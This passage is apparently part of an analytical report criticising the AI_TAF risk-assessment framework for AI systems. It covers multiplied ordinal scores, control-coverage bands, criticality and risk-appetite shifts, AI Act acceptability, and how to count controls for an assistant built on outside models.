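Model extraction drops off the list of threats to treat at once, leaving two instead of three. It would drop off even if the shop had no controls against it, because the score would be 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, which is still medium, and one step up would not make it very high. The disagreement about data poisoning doesn't change the list either. If vulnerability to data poisoning is substantial, the threat scores 60, which is high, and the attackers' skill raises that to very high.

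What should happen next year is less certain. The level above medium on the four-level risk scale is high, but the article rates overloading as "substantial", as if the scale had five levels. If "substantial" is a valid risk level, the shop would accept the risks of model extraction, model evasion and overloading without acting on them. The management needs to settle this before using the results, because it affects the response to three of the seven threats.

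The attacker rating matters even more. AI_TAF treats it as optional, and few small shops will have criminal investigations to base it on. Without it, the team-adjusted level is final, and a high-maturity administrator lowers manipulation and data poisoning from very high to high. The shop would then have no threats to treat immediately. No threat could reach very high, even with a score of 125, as long as the team's maturity was at least medium.

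### How coverage limits the risk score

AI_TAF multiplies the three levels to get R, so a low value for any one of them limits R. The threat and impact levels are each at most 5, so R can't exceed 25 times the vulnerability level.

| Vulnerability level | Coverage under the repaired rule | Highest possible score | Highest possible risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (5) | 0% | 125 | very high |
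| High (4) | above 0%, up to 40% | 100 | very high |
| Substantial (3) | above 40%, up to 60% | 75 | high |
| Medium (2) | above 60%, up to 80% | 50 | medium |
| Low (1) | above 80% | 25 | medium |

Having more than 60% of the listed controls for a threat therefore rules out a high risk score, whatever the threat and however bad the harm. The adjustment for people can raise the level by one step, but only to high, so a shop with this treatment rule would never act immediately on a threat with that much coverage.

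Manipulation has the highest possible threat and impact levels, so it shows the effect of coverage clearly. With four of its eight controls in place, coverage is 50% and the score is 75. That is high, and the attackers' skill raises it to very high, so the shop must act at once. With any five controls, coverage is 62.5% and the score is 50, so the shop can wait until next year. Adding the other three lowers the score to 25, but the risk level stays medium.

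The entry for manipulation also combines two kinds of attack, each with its own four controls. Those for crafted inputs include adversarial training and anomaly detection, and those for prompts that bypass restrictions include prompt filtering and sandboxed execution. Suppose the shop installs all four controls for crafted inputs but only one for prompt attacks. The combined count is five of eight, so the risk score is 50. If the assessor counted prompt attacks separately, coverage would be one of four and the score would be 5 × 4 × 5 = 100, or very high. The limit created by the multiplication makes the choice of how to group threats much more important than it looks.

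The threat and impact levels limit the score in the same way. If the shop expects an attack once in ten years, the score can't exceed 25, even with the worst possible impact and no controls. Of the 125 possible combinations of the three levels, 77 give a low risk, 31 medium, 10 high and 7 very high, even though the very high range is about twice as wide as each of the others.

### Why multiplying ranks is unsafe

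Multiplying levels, like adding them, can rank threats differently depending on which numbers label the levels. For example, a threat with levels 5, 1 and 3 for threat, vulnerability and impact has a product of 15, and another with levels 3, 2 and 3 has a product of 18, so the second looks worse. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 among the alternative ways to number five levels. With those numbers, the products are 64 and 32, so the first threat looks twice as bad.

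This alternative is plausible for the threat level, because *AI_TAF* defines its five threat levels as one occurrence in ten years, one in five, one in two, one a year and two a year. The highest level is therefore 20 times as frequent as the lowest, but its number is only five times as large. If the assessor uses AI_TAF's yearly rates for the threat level and keeps the other numbers, the order of the two threats reverses, with the first scoring 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 and the second 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3.

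The shop's threat scores also depend on how the levels are numbered. On the usual scale of 1 to 5, model extraction scores 32 and overloading 30, which are both medium, while inherited bias scores 20, which is low. If the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, all three threats score 128.

If one threat is at least as high as another on all three scales and higher on at least one, its product is larger under any numbering. Manipulation therefore always ranks above every other threat, since all its levels are 5. Data poisoning always ranks above model extraction and model inversion, but not always above model evasion, which has a higher vulnerability level. An assessor who thought that having no controls was far worse than having a few could reasonably put model evasion above data poisoning. Of the 21 pairs of threats in the recalculated example, only 10 have an order that doesn't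 depend on the numbering.

Multiplication can also put real quantities in the wrong order. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-level scales for amount and frequency, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, but the plane loses 200 litres a year and the car only 26. Krisper puts the car's yearly loss at about 100 litres, which understates the reversal. The reversal occurs because the amount scale puts every leak above ten litres in the same level, which hides how large the plane's leaks are.

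*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes such errors in tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Typical tables could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They could give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the tables could lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI_TAF multiplies three ratings instead of looking up two, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to it, but it uses the same kind of coarse levels that cause these problems.

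Even with better numbers, the formula could give the wrong answer because it ignores correlations between its parts. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) raises this among other objections to nearly the same formula, as used to protect US infrastructure from terrorist attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's prompt filter is off for half the year. While it is off, attackers try at a rate of ten times a year and succeed half the time. While it is on, they try at a rate of twice a year and succeed one time in ten. The shop should expect 2.5 successful attacks while the filter is off and 0.1 while it is on, or 2.6 in total. Multiplying the average rate of six attempts a year by the average success rate of 30% gives only 1.8. The product is too low because attackers try more often when the chatbot is easier to attack.

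Cox also objects that intelligent attackers adapt to what the defender does. If the shop secures its training data, they may switch to manipulating prompts, but an assessor who takes threat levels from past logs won't see this until it has happened. Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attackers' best response to each possible defence and then chooses. Such a model would suit the shop's question better than seven separate scores, but a single administrator would probably struggle to estimate what attackers want and how much extra effort or money each defence would require of them.

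Krisper would abandon ordinal scoring and have assessors estimate ranges for real quantities, such as attacks per year and euros lost per attack, then simulate the possible losses. This avoids arithmetic on ranks and shows how uncertain the estimates are. But for a new chatbot, the ranges would be mostly guesswork. Krisper accepts that assessors using quantitative methods can overlook an important factor too, and may wait years for feedback on their accuracy.

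### The reply that the score only sets priorities

Seralidou and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They describe the score as "a composite ordinal index", so a score of 80 doesn't mean a likelihood of 80%. They also recognise that different combinations can give the same product. For example, a frequent but almost harmless threat (threat 5, vulnerability 4, impact 1) and a rare but serious one (threat 1, vulnerability 4, impact 5) both score 20. AI_TAF therefore reports the three levels along with the score, and owners should look at them before choosing controls. The paper calls the one-level adjustment for people a "heuristic correction".

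The reply addresses the mistake of reading the score as a probability, but not the changes in order, and an index for setting priorities needs a reliable order above all else. Reporting the three levels helps because a reader can check whether one threat is worse than another on every scale. But the shop's treatment rule uses only the final level, so anyone who follows it can ignore the components.

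NVIDIA, the chip maker, defends a similar multiplied score in much the same way. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) multiply the frequency of a hazard by its severity and by how hard it is to detect or predict, which gives a score from 1 to 64. They consider the exact score of a single risk uninformative but value comparing scores across models and types of risk. In their example, three controls lower the disinformation score from 49 to 5. But their formula can't produce 49, because the highest possible score is 64 and the next highest is 48.

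*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the score for each component. AI_TAF is clearer because it states rates for its threat levels and bases its vulnerability levels on a list of controls, which lets readers find the errors in its example.

Medical physicists have set stricter limits on what such a score may mean. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of checking radiation plans before proton therapy for cancer. Experts rated 44 possible failures for severity, occurrence and detectability, and each failure's risk score was the product of its three ratings. Emert and colleagues set out the objections to multiplying ranks but keep the product as a "semi-quantitative surrogate score". They compare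 each method with the same treatment process without any such checks, and warn against reading the results as calibrated estimates of clinical risk.

This use is safer than AI_TAF's in one respect. When a check lowers one of a failure's three ratings and leaves the other two alone, the product of the ratings falls whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. The shop could use AI_TAF in the same way, to record that a new control had moved one threat down a level. But the size of the fall depends on the numbers chosen. Emert and colleagues report that checks based on machine log files lowered the total score by 40.3% and checks based on measurements lowered it by 34.7%. Different numbers for the same levels could change that gap or even reverse it.

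They also point out that fixed thresholds for an acceptable score are hard to compare between institutions, and cite a study in which experienced assessors' scores varied by a factor of ten. Because AI_TAF multiplies its three ratings, small disagreements can produce almost as large a difference. If one assessor rates a threat 2, 2 and 2 and another rates it 4, 4 and 4, each rating is only one level from the middle of the scale, but the scores are 8 (low) and 64 (high).

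Car makers no longer multiply the ratings in one of their standard methods, the AIAG-VDA version of failure mode and effects analysis. The method also rates severity, occurrence and detection, but it uses a table to assign each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*. The team must find a suitable action or improve its controls if the priority is high, should do so if it is medium, and could do so if it is low.

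AI_TAF could also use such a table. Its designers would have to decide how soon an owner should act for each of the 125 combinations. They could give a rare but severe threat with no controls a higher priority than its score of 25 allows, and they would no longer need the same limit on every threat with more than 60% coverage. The table would still rely on coarse levels and the designers' judgment, so Cox's criticisms would still apply. But an owner who disagreed with a priority could ask why the designers chose that entry, which is much harder to do with a product of three ranks.

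## The same coverage in a high-risk system: criticality and risk appetite

The shop's chatbot has the lowest of AI_TAF's five criticality levels, so its assessor used the default scales. If a system could do more harm, AI_TAF lets the assessor change the threat and vulnerability scales, so that the same share of controls can give a worse vulnerability level. The assessor can also change the scales to suit the organisation's risk appetite, the amount and type of risk it is willing to accept in pursuit of its objectives.

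### Five levels of criticality

*AI_TAF* bases criticality on how much a system threatens people's health, safety and rights, and on its status under two EU laws. The AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, and the NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity requirements for organisations in sectors such as energy and healthcare.

| Criticality | Harm to people | Legal status or service |
|---|---|---|
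| Very high | extreme threat | high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act |
| High | significant threat | an operator of essential services uses it to deliver a service in NIS2's Annex I |
| Substantial | notable risk | an operator of essential services uses it to support a service in NIS2's Annex II |
| Medium | moderate risk | helps provide an Annex II service, perhaps under another kind of operator |
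| Low | little or no risk | usually needs little regulation |

The article doesn't explain whether a system has to meet both criteria for a level or only one. The difference could change the rating of a tool that ranks job applicants. Employment is on the AI Act's Annex III list of high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review. If legal status is enough, the tool's criticality is therefore very high. But an assessor who also requires an "extreme threat" to people might rate the tool one or two levels lower, because the harm is a biased ranking of applicants.

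A system's criticality level applies to all its assets. If the ranking tool includes a public glossary of job titles, the glossary has the same level as the model that ranks the applicants, and the assessor may use the stricter scales for both.

### One system on two sets of scales

*AI_TAF* gives one example of a stricter level for each scale. In a system of very high criticality, a threat is rated very high if it has occurred twice in the last ten years, instead of twice a year. Vulnerability could be rated very high whenever coverage is "less than 80–90%", instead of only when no controls are in place.

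Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' complaints, and then uses the same model, with the same safeguards, to rank job applicants. The company has seven of the ten available controls (70%) against attempts to manipulate the model through the text it reads. Records show two such attacks in ten years. Few AI systems have run that long, so an assessor would probably need records from similar ones. The impact level is 4 in both uses. The table multiplies the three levels, as AI_TAF does, and leaves out the later adjustment for the people involved.

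| Scales | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Score | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both default | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | low |
| Only threat shifted | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 | medium |
| Only vulnerability shifted | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 | medium |
| Both shifted | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 | very high |

The score rises from 16 to 100 although the company has removed no controls and the attacks are no more frequent. AI_TAF makes both shifts optional, so three assessors who agree on all the facts could report three different risk levels, one low, one medium and one very high.

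With both scales shifted, the score is 25 times the impact level whenever coverage is below the limit, no matter how many controls the company has. This system therefore scores 100 with either no controls or seven, although on the default scale installing those seven would have lowered the company's vulnerability from very high to medium. An eighth control would change the score only if the assessor had set the limit at 80% instead of 90%.

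The article doesn't give the rest of the shifted bands. If very high covers everything below 80%, the other four levels have to fit between 80% and 100%. However the assessor divides that range, four levels need at least four possible coverage values, which takes a list of at least 15 controls. With a limit of 90%, it takes at least 30. The longest list in the chatbot example has eight controls, so the only possible values above 80% are 87.5% and 100%, and the only one above 90% is 100%. In practice, the five-level scale then tests only whether all or nearly all the controls are in place.

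The threat scale has a similar gap. If two occurrences in ten years count as very high, the assessor must fit the other four levels below that rate, but AI_TAF's lowest default rate is already once in ten years. An assessor who wants to use the shifted scales must first define most of the levels on both.

### Does criticality count the same harm twice?

One objection to the shifted scales is that the formula already includes harm through impact. Criticality is also a judgment about harm, so if it raises the threat and vulnerability levels too, the same harm can increase all three numbers that the assessor multiplies.

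The objection is only partly right for AI_TAF, because its impact scale covers effects on qualities such as fairness and robustness, which is narrower than harm to people. A level of 4 means substantial effects on most of those qualities. The same loss of fairness could therefore score 4 whether the model sorts complaints or decides who gets a job interview, so criticality would add information to the impact level. But *AI_TAF* also allows assessors to consider legal, financial and other consequences when they assess impact. If they do, they have already counted some of what makes the system critical.

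An assessor can check for this by asking whether the same failure would have a lower impact level in a less critical system. If it would, the impact level already reflects the system's criticality.

Caution should rise with the stakes, as defenders of the shift can argue, but this doesn't require different threat or vulnerability levels. In an earlier example, a €500 control paid for itself if it cut the yearly probability of a €10,000 loss by 5 percentage points. For a €1 million loss, a cut of 0.05 percentage points is enough. The owner therefore has good reason to be far more cautious in the second case, even though the attacks are equally frequent and the controls equally good.

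AI_TAF can't express such a difference through impact alone, because its highest impact level is only five times its lowest. The shift compensates for this, but very unevenly. For example, two systems with a threat level of 2 and an impact level of 4, one with no controls and one with 85% coverage, score 40 and 8 by default. If the assessor shifts both scales and puts the limit at 90%, both score 100. The shift multiplies the unprotected system's score by 2.5 and the well-protected system's by 12.5. There is no reason why higher stakes should raise the better-protected system's score more.

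A better argument for strictness is that mistakes about controls do more harm in a critical system. Crediting a filter that doesn't work may lead to a few misfiled complaints in the complaints system, but many unfair rejections in the applicant tool. This is a reason to require stronger evidence before counting a control. If only four of the company's seven controls have passed a test, the assessor of the applicant tool could count four and report 40%. The vulnerability level would then be worse because of evidence about the defences. Similarly, if applicants have more reason than customers to manipulate the model, the assessor should estimate a higher rate of attacks.

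If a vulnerability level measures how open a system is to a threat, it shouldn't change when only the stakes do. The shift makes sense if the level instead indicates whether the protection is good enough for this use, but then the level already includes the stakes, and multiplying it by impact counts them twice.

*Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a more obvious version of the same problem. It multiplies a system's criticality, autonomy, access permissions and impact, each scored from 1 to 3. Criticality covers what breaks if the service is unavailable, wrong or hostile. Impact includes which systems a single failure could disable and for how long. If one possible outage raises both scores from 1 to 3, it multiplies the product by nine instead of three.

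In the alliance's example, an AI agent that can change access rights scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. The paper gives the product as 48, but it is 54, and no four such scores multiply to 48. The same figure appears in *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a summary the alliance published two weeks earlier.

### Requiring more controls instead

A framework can also account for higher stakes by keeping the same bands and requiring more controls. US federal agencies must protect their systems with a minimum set of controls, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides three such sets, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency rates the harm that a loss of each of confidentiality, integrity and availability would cause, and the highest of the three ratings determines which set applies.

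The low baseline has 149 items, the moderate 287 and the high 370, according to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*. These counts include enhancements that extend a basic control. A system with exactly the 149 items in the low baseline has 100% of what a low-impact system needs, but the same items cover at most 52% of the moderate baseline and 40% of the high one, and the agency can list what is missing.

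NIST lets agencies adapt a baseline, but they must account for every control in it, record why they left any out and have the responsible officials approve the plan. They can also substitute a control that gives comparable protection. A small organisation without enough staff to separate duties might audit its work more often instead.

NIST also allows an exception to the rule that the highest rating decides. If a system is moderate-impact only because of confidentiality, the agency may use the low baseline for controls that protect only availability, provided a risk assessment supports it. AI_TAF has no comparable rule for the glossary in the applicant tool.

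Completing a baseline doesn't prove that a system is hard to attack. The baselines don't address malicious insiders or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who pursue a target over a long time), so an organisation that faces either will probably need more controls.

A baseline also depends on which harms the ratings cover. In a draft outline of extra guidance for predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that the systems are moderate-impact and already have the moderate baseline. It has asked for comments on this assumption. One of the outline's two examples is software that scans résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed, a use that is normally high-risk in the EU. Both ratings can be right because NIST's concerns a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while the AI Act's also covers harm to people's rights.

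The Cloud Security Alliance applies baselines to its own catalogue of more than 240 AI controls. Low-risk systems need a core set, medium-risk systems need most of the catalogue, and high-risk systems need every relevant control. In the alliance's example, a company applies 150 controls to a medium-risk system and the full catalogue to a high-risk one, so the medium-risk system meets its requirement with at most 62.5% of the list. The paper doesn't give the scores that separate the tiers, so the choice of tier depends on a judgment about the worst plausible outcome. These judgments can differ for similar systems. The alliance puts a shop's support chatbot that can issue refunds in the medium tier, while AI_TAF gives its shop's chatbot, which processes orders, low criticality.

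*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, covers six qualities of an AI system: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors give each quality its own "protection requirement" of low, medium or high, depending on the damage a failure could cause. The requirement for fairness is high for a system that decides on loans, medium for one that suggests whom to tag in a photo, and low for one that predicts machine failures.

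If the requirement for a quality is low, the assessor doesn't examine that quality further. The requirement for reliability can't be low, because the owner could then replace the system with random output. If the requirement isn't low, the assessor analyses the risks, sets targets suited to the system and judges whether the measures together meet them. Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal thresholds, because a number that suits one application may be too lax or too strict for another. They also don't expect an owner to adopt every measure in the catalogue.

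This avoids treating a whole system as critical because one part is, and it doesn't penalise an owner for omitting measures the system doesn't need. But it takes more expertise than counting controls, and two assessors could set different targets for the same system. Also, if an assessor wrongly rates a quality "low", nobody looks at it again.

The company with the language model could combine these ideas with a count. Suppose it requires six of its ten controls for ordinary uses and all ten for high-risk ones, and has those six in place plus one more. The complaints system then has every control it needs, and the applicant tool lacks three named controls. Both have 70% coverage and a medium vulnerability level, so a reader can compare them. But the company must still calculate coverage from all ten controls. If it divides by the number of required controls instead, the complaints system's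 coverage rises to 100%, and the measurement then depends on the stakes. Someone also has to decide which controls to require, and has to justify that choice as well as the band boundaries are justified.

### Risk appetite in the score and in the decision

In AI_TAF's example, the shop uses its risk appetite only to set the rule for which risks to treat at once, postpone or accept. A bolder or more cautious shop could set a different rule without changing any scores.

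*AI_TAF* also allows risk appetite to change the threat and vulnerability scales. Its examples only make the scales stricter, but the framework doesn't prevent an owner with a large risk appetite from making them more lenient. Low criticality can also make scoring more lenient, as in FAITH's fact-checking pilot, which capped likelihood for that reason.

Suppose a system has 35% coverage, a threat level of 5 and an impact level of 4. On the default scales, its vulnerability is high (4) and its risk score is 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, which is very high. Under the shop's rule, the owner must act at once. If the owner starts the medium band at 30% instead of 60%, vulnerability is medium (2) and the score falls to 5 × 2 × 4 = 40, a medium risk that the owner can accept.

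The owner could also keep the default bands and accept a very high risk. The system stays the same either way, but accepting the risk records a decision that an auditor can question. Moving the bands leaves only a medium risk on record, which nobody needed to discuss, and also shifts responsibility from the managers who accept the risk to the assessor who measures it.

Risk appetite can also be counted twice. A cautious company might tighten the bands and decide to treat medium risks immediately, without noticing that tightening the bands had already turned its medium risks into high ones.

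Each way of allowing for stakes or appetite leaves something out of the record.

| What the organisation changes | What the record shows | What a later reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The bands | vulnerability is very high | the system has seven of ten controls and would be medium by default |
| The required controls | the system meets all its requirements | the required list may be a small part of the catalogue |
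| The decision rule | the owner accepts a medium risk | why the threshold is there, and how much risk the owner has accepted in total |

The first omission is the hardest to repair later. Looking at the three levels separately, as AI_TAF advises, doesn't help if the assessor has already shifted two of them. A vulnerability level of 5 could then mean that no controls are in place or that nearly 90% are.

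Moving the bands also makes it hard to compare assessments over time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether some systems are high-risk. The definition no longer covers AI that only optimises performance or assists users. Suppose a manufacturer had treated an AI tool that optimises a machine's output as high-risk, and now reclassifies it as low in criticality. At 70% coverage, the tool's vulnerability level could fall from very high to medium, and a chart of these levels would show an improvement in security even though no controls had been added.

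An assessor who shifts a scale can prevent most of these problems by recording the number of controls in place, the number available, the estimated frequency of the threat and the level on the default scale. The record should also include the reason for the shift and the approver's name. It is best to set the bands before counting the controls, so that nobody can choose them to fit the result.

### Acceptable risk under the AI Act

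For high-risk systems in the EU, the owner's risk appetite alone can't determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Act's rule on risk management, published online by the European Commission as *Article 9*, requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the system's overall remaining risk, be "judged to be acceptable". The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must meet this requirement.

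The rule concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which often fall on people outside the organisation. A shop can reasonably accept the risk of losing some of its own money, but a company would find it much harder to justify accepting a risk of discrimination against job applicants to suit its own objectives.

Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, and add suitable controls for risks they can't eliminate. A score below the company's own threshold therefore doesn't alone justify leaving out a feasible improvement. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably address through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information.

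The shop's treatment rule would fail the test in another way, because it considers each threat separately. Ten medium risks would each count as acceptable, and nobody would have to check whether they were acceptable together.

Article 9 sets no coverage percentage, and neither set of AI_TAF bands can show whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. A system with 95% coverage could still pose an unacceptable risk if it lacks the control that would catch discrimination, while one with 70% could pass if its controls deal adequately with the hazards. Providers must also test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. For the applicant tool, this might be a maximum rate at which manipulated applications get a better ranking, which can't be derived from a count of controls.

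Before the law was final, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's original proposal took an unworkable approach to acceptable risk. It supported amendments that would make reasonableness, costs and benefits part of judging whether a risk is acceptable. The final wording still leaves providers to justify how much risk they accept.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as the applicant tool, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. The European Union said it amended the Act partly because technical standards were late and national systems for checking compliance were delayed. An AI_TAF assessor can already use the high-risk categories to set a system's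 criticality, but until those dates a very high criticality level doesn't mean the provider is legally required to meet Article 9.

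## A fact-checking assistant: which controls belong in the count

A company that builds its product on someone else's AI model can't implement every control in a catalogue, because only the supplier can access some parts of the system. Tsalapati and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied AI_TAF_V1, the first version of FAITH's framework, to an assistant for journalists. They marked 15 of the 24 controls on their list as not applicable. The assistant's highest possible coverage is 37.5% if N includes those 15 controls and 100% if it excludes them.

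### Four components built on outside models

The assistant checks the text of news articles. Its Claim Detection component picks out the main claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. Match to Debunked Claims looks for a similar claim in a local database of fact-checks, and Match to Other Articles searches the web for sources that refute the original claim. Hate Speech Detection detects hate speech in a text and classifies it by type. An outside company, Groq, supplies all the language models, including Meta's Llama.

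In 17 workshops, 75 media professionals judged how badly the business would suffer if the assistant failed on qualities such as privacy or fairness. They rated the impact of a privacy failure as very high, since journalists may give the tool unpublished reports or confidential documents. They rated the impact of a failure in fairness, or in accuracy and robustness, as high.

The likelihood ratings are based on less evidence, because few incident records exist for tools of this kind. The developers and the risk assessor relied on the literature and their knowledge of each component. They considered how much skill an attack needs, how exposed the component is and whether it generates text. They also capped every likelihood because the assistant has low criticality under the AI Act. The cap is hard to see in the results, since 10 of the 20 ratings in the main threat table are "more than once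 a year", the highest frequency that appears in the paper. The reason for the cap is also doubtful, because people who spread disinformation may want to attack a tool designed to expose them even if its failure would do little harm.

Tsalapati and colleagues assessed each component separately. They rated evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to mislead the model, as "never" for the fact-check database and once a year for the other three components. But the database receives its claims from Claim Detection, so even if the database itself is safe, it will search for the wrong thing if an attacker distorts a claim there.

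### Nine applicable entries out of 24

The control list comes from ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), which has 37 controls. The nine marked as applicable are mostly organisational and include staff training, role-based access rights, a risk analysis and a review of the relevant laws. Two of the nine apply only partly: monitoring whether the model works properly, and meeting third parties' security requirements.

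Tsalapati and colleagues don't report how many of the nine controls are in place or assign vulnerability levels. If all nine were in place, coverage of the full list would be 9/24, or 37.5%, which is high vulnerability under the repaired version of AI_TAF's bands. Coverage of the applicable list would be 9/9, or 100%, which is low vulnerability. The choice of list alone would change a threat's risk score by a factor of four. If the assessor gave no credit for the two "partly" entries, coverage of the applicable list would drop to 7/9, or 78%, which is medium vulnerability.

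However, AI_TAF rates each threat separately and ENISA maps its controls to threats, so an assessor can combine that mapping with the marks in the fact-checking study. The table again assumes that every applicable control is in place.

| Threat | Controls ENISA lists | Marked applicable | Coverage of ENISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Poisoning | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Failure or malfunction | 10 | 6 | 60% |
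| Human error | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Denial of service | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the assessor counts only the applicable controls, the first four threats all have 100% coverage. Staff training alone gives evasion full coverage. For poisoning, the five controls are training, role-based access, identity checks, monitoring and a process for keeping up with new attacks. None of them inspects the data the assistant takes in, yet by the study's estimate, poisoned web content will affect Match to Other Articles more than once a year.

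Denial of service, in which an attacker's input overloads the system, has no coverage figure under this rule. ENISA lists one control against it, "Control all data used by the ML model", which the study marks as not applicable, and dropping that control leaves 0/0. Three of the four components face this threat more than once a year. The catalogue classes denial of service as a kind of failure, so an assessor could argue for adding the ten controls for failure in general. Coverage of the combined list would be 6/11, or 55%.

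### What each rule for "not applicable" rewards

The study's table has only two marks, but the text describes three groups of controls. The developers can apply some controls to the components they own. They can't build others into the model but can still manage them through the supplier, for example by checking how it keeps its software secure. The rest depend entirely on attestation, meaning a formal statement from the supplier that it has done the work. This last group includes cleaning and enlarging the training data, along with the model's own bias and robustness.

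The table doesn't separate the two supplier groups, so a reader has to guess where some entries belong. The text also contradicts the table by describing "Control all data" as applicable to the fact-check database, while the table marks it as not applicable both times it appears.

Some of the other marks look too generous to the developers. One entry is to assess how exposed the model is. Tsalapati and colleagues do this when they point out that anyone can download the Llama models, design an attack on their own computer and send the finished input to the assistant. Another entry is to modify inputs before the model processes them, which ENISA says an owner can do once a model is in use. The developers could do this in their own software before sending text to Groq. And including the assistant in the organisation's backup and recovery plans doesn't require access to the model.

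Even with perfect marks, the assessor must decide how to treat controls that only a supplier can carry out. The next table compares four rules for doing so, assuming that the nine applicable controls are in place and that four entries depend entirely on attestation.

| Rule | Coverage | Level | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all entries, but only the developers' own work | 9/24 = 37.5% | high | training a model in-house |
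| Drop every entry marked not applicable | 9/9 = 100% | low | outsourcing |
| Drop only the entries that need attestation | 9/20 = 45% | substantial | managing the supplier |
| Count all entries and accept supplier evidence | 37.5% to 100% | high to low | collecting supplier evidence |

Leaving out every control that doesn't apply can make outsourcing look like an improvement. Suppose a team trains its own model and has 12 of the 24 controls, including the nine on the applicable list, for a coverage of 50%. It then switches to an outside model and abandons the three controls on training. Coverage rises to 100%, although the team is doing less and hasn't asked the supplier any questions. The threat of poisoned training data remains, but it now depends on the supplier's controls, which nobody has counted. ENISA treats a contract with a third party that has poor security as a vulnerability in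 itself, but a score calculated this way wouldn't show it.

Counting only the developers' own work has the opposite effect, capping the assistant's score at 37.5% however careful Groq is. A small team could raise its score by training its own model, even if it did the job worse than a specialist supplier would.

Accepting supplier evidence avoids both problems, but the score then depends on what counts as evidence. A line in a sales brochure and an independent test report would each add one to k unless the rule distinguishes them. The developers also have more than one supplier. Groq runs the Llama models but Meta trained them, so a statement from Groq wouldn't show how Meta cleaned the training data.

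Of the four, the rule that drops only attestation-dependent entries is perhaps the best compromise for a single score, because it gives the developers a reason to check their supplier without holding them responsible for what they can't check. But it still removes the model's bias and robustness from the score, which are among the most important qualities in a tool that classifies hate speech. It is safer to report two separate fractions, such as "9 of 9 developer controls in place, 0 of 15 supplier controls confirmed". A reader can then see that the developers have put their own controls in place and that nobody has verified the supplier's. Tsalapati and colleagues call for a dedicated set of controls for AI built on third-party models.

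### Duplicates, splits and new editions

Some of the 24 entries are repeats. Assessing the model's exposure and controlling all data each appear twice. The table seems to follow the order of ENISA's mapping, which lists a control under each threat it helps address. Repeats don't affect separate counts for each threat, but they distort a combined total.

Two more entries may be the same control under different names. "Establish security process to maintain a good security level of the components" is marked not applicable, while "Implement processes to maintain security levels of ML components over time" is marked applicable. ENISA's mapping treats the lack of such a process as a vulnerability and implementing one as the remedy. In the evasion row, however, the vulnerability's text appears in the controls column, apparently by mistake. The study may have treated that text as an extra control.

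The catalogue also places two entries, on reliable sources and on cleaning training data, under "Control all data", but counts them separately in its total of 37. The study's table omits seven controls that the catalogue lists against the five threats, including documentation, asset management and detecting security incidents. The developers could probably carry out these three themselves, and Tsalapati and colleagues don't explain why the seven are missing.

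Each way of tidying the list of controls gives a different result for the same assistant. The calculation assumes that the applicable controls in the study's table are in place and that the missing ones aren't.

| Treatment of the list | k | N | Coverage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9 | 24 | 37.5% | high |
| Remove the two repeats | 9 | 22 | 40.9% | substantial |
| Also merge the two process entries, as applicable | 9 | 21 | 42.9% | substantial |
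| Merge them as not applicable instead | 8 | 21 | 38.1% | high |
| Merge as applicable, and fold in the two data entries | 9 | 19 | 47.4% | substantial |
| Merge as applicable, and add the seven missing controls | 9 | 28 | 32.1% | high |
| Use the whole catalogue | 9 | 37 | 24.3% | high |

Removing the repeats is plainly correct for a combined total, and that alone moves the assistant into a better band. It is less clear whether to make the other changes. ENISA doesn't present its catalogue as a list that every system should complete, so using the whole catalogue is less neutral than it sounds. ENISA found no single strategy for choosing controls and advises owners to consider how they use the system.

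Splitting a control can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the owner has it. If a catalogue divides one control into several and so adds m entries, coverage becomes

(k + m) / (N + m) if the control is in place, and k / (N + m) if it is missing.

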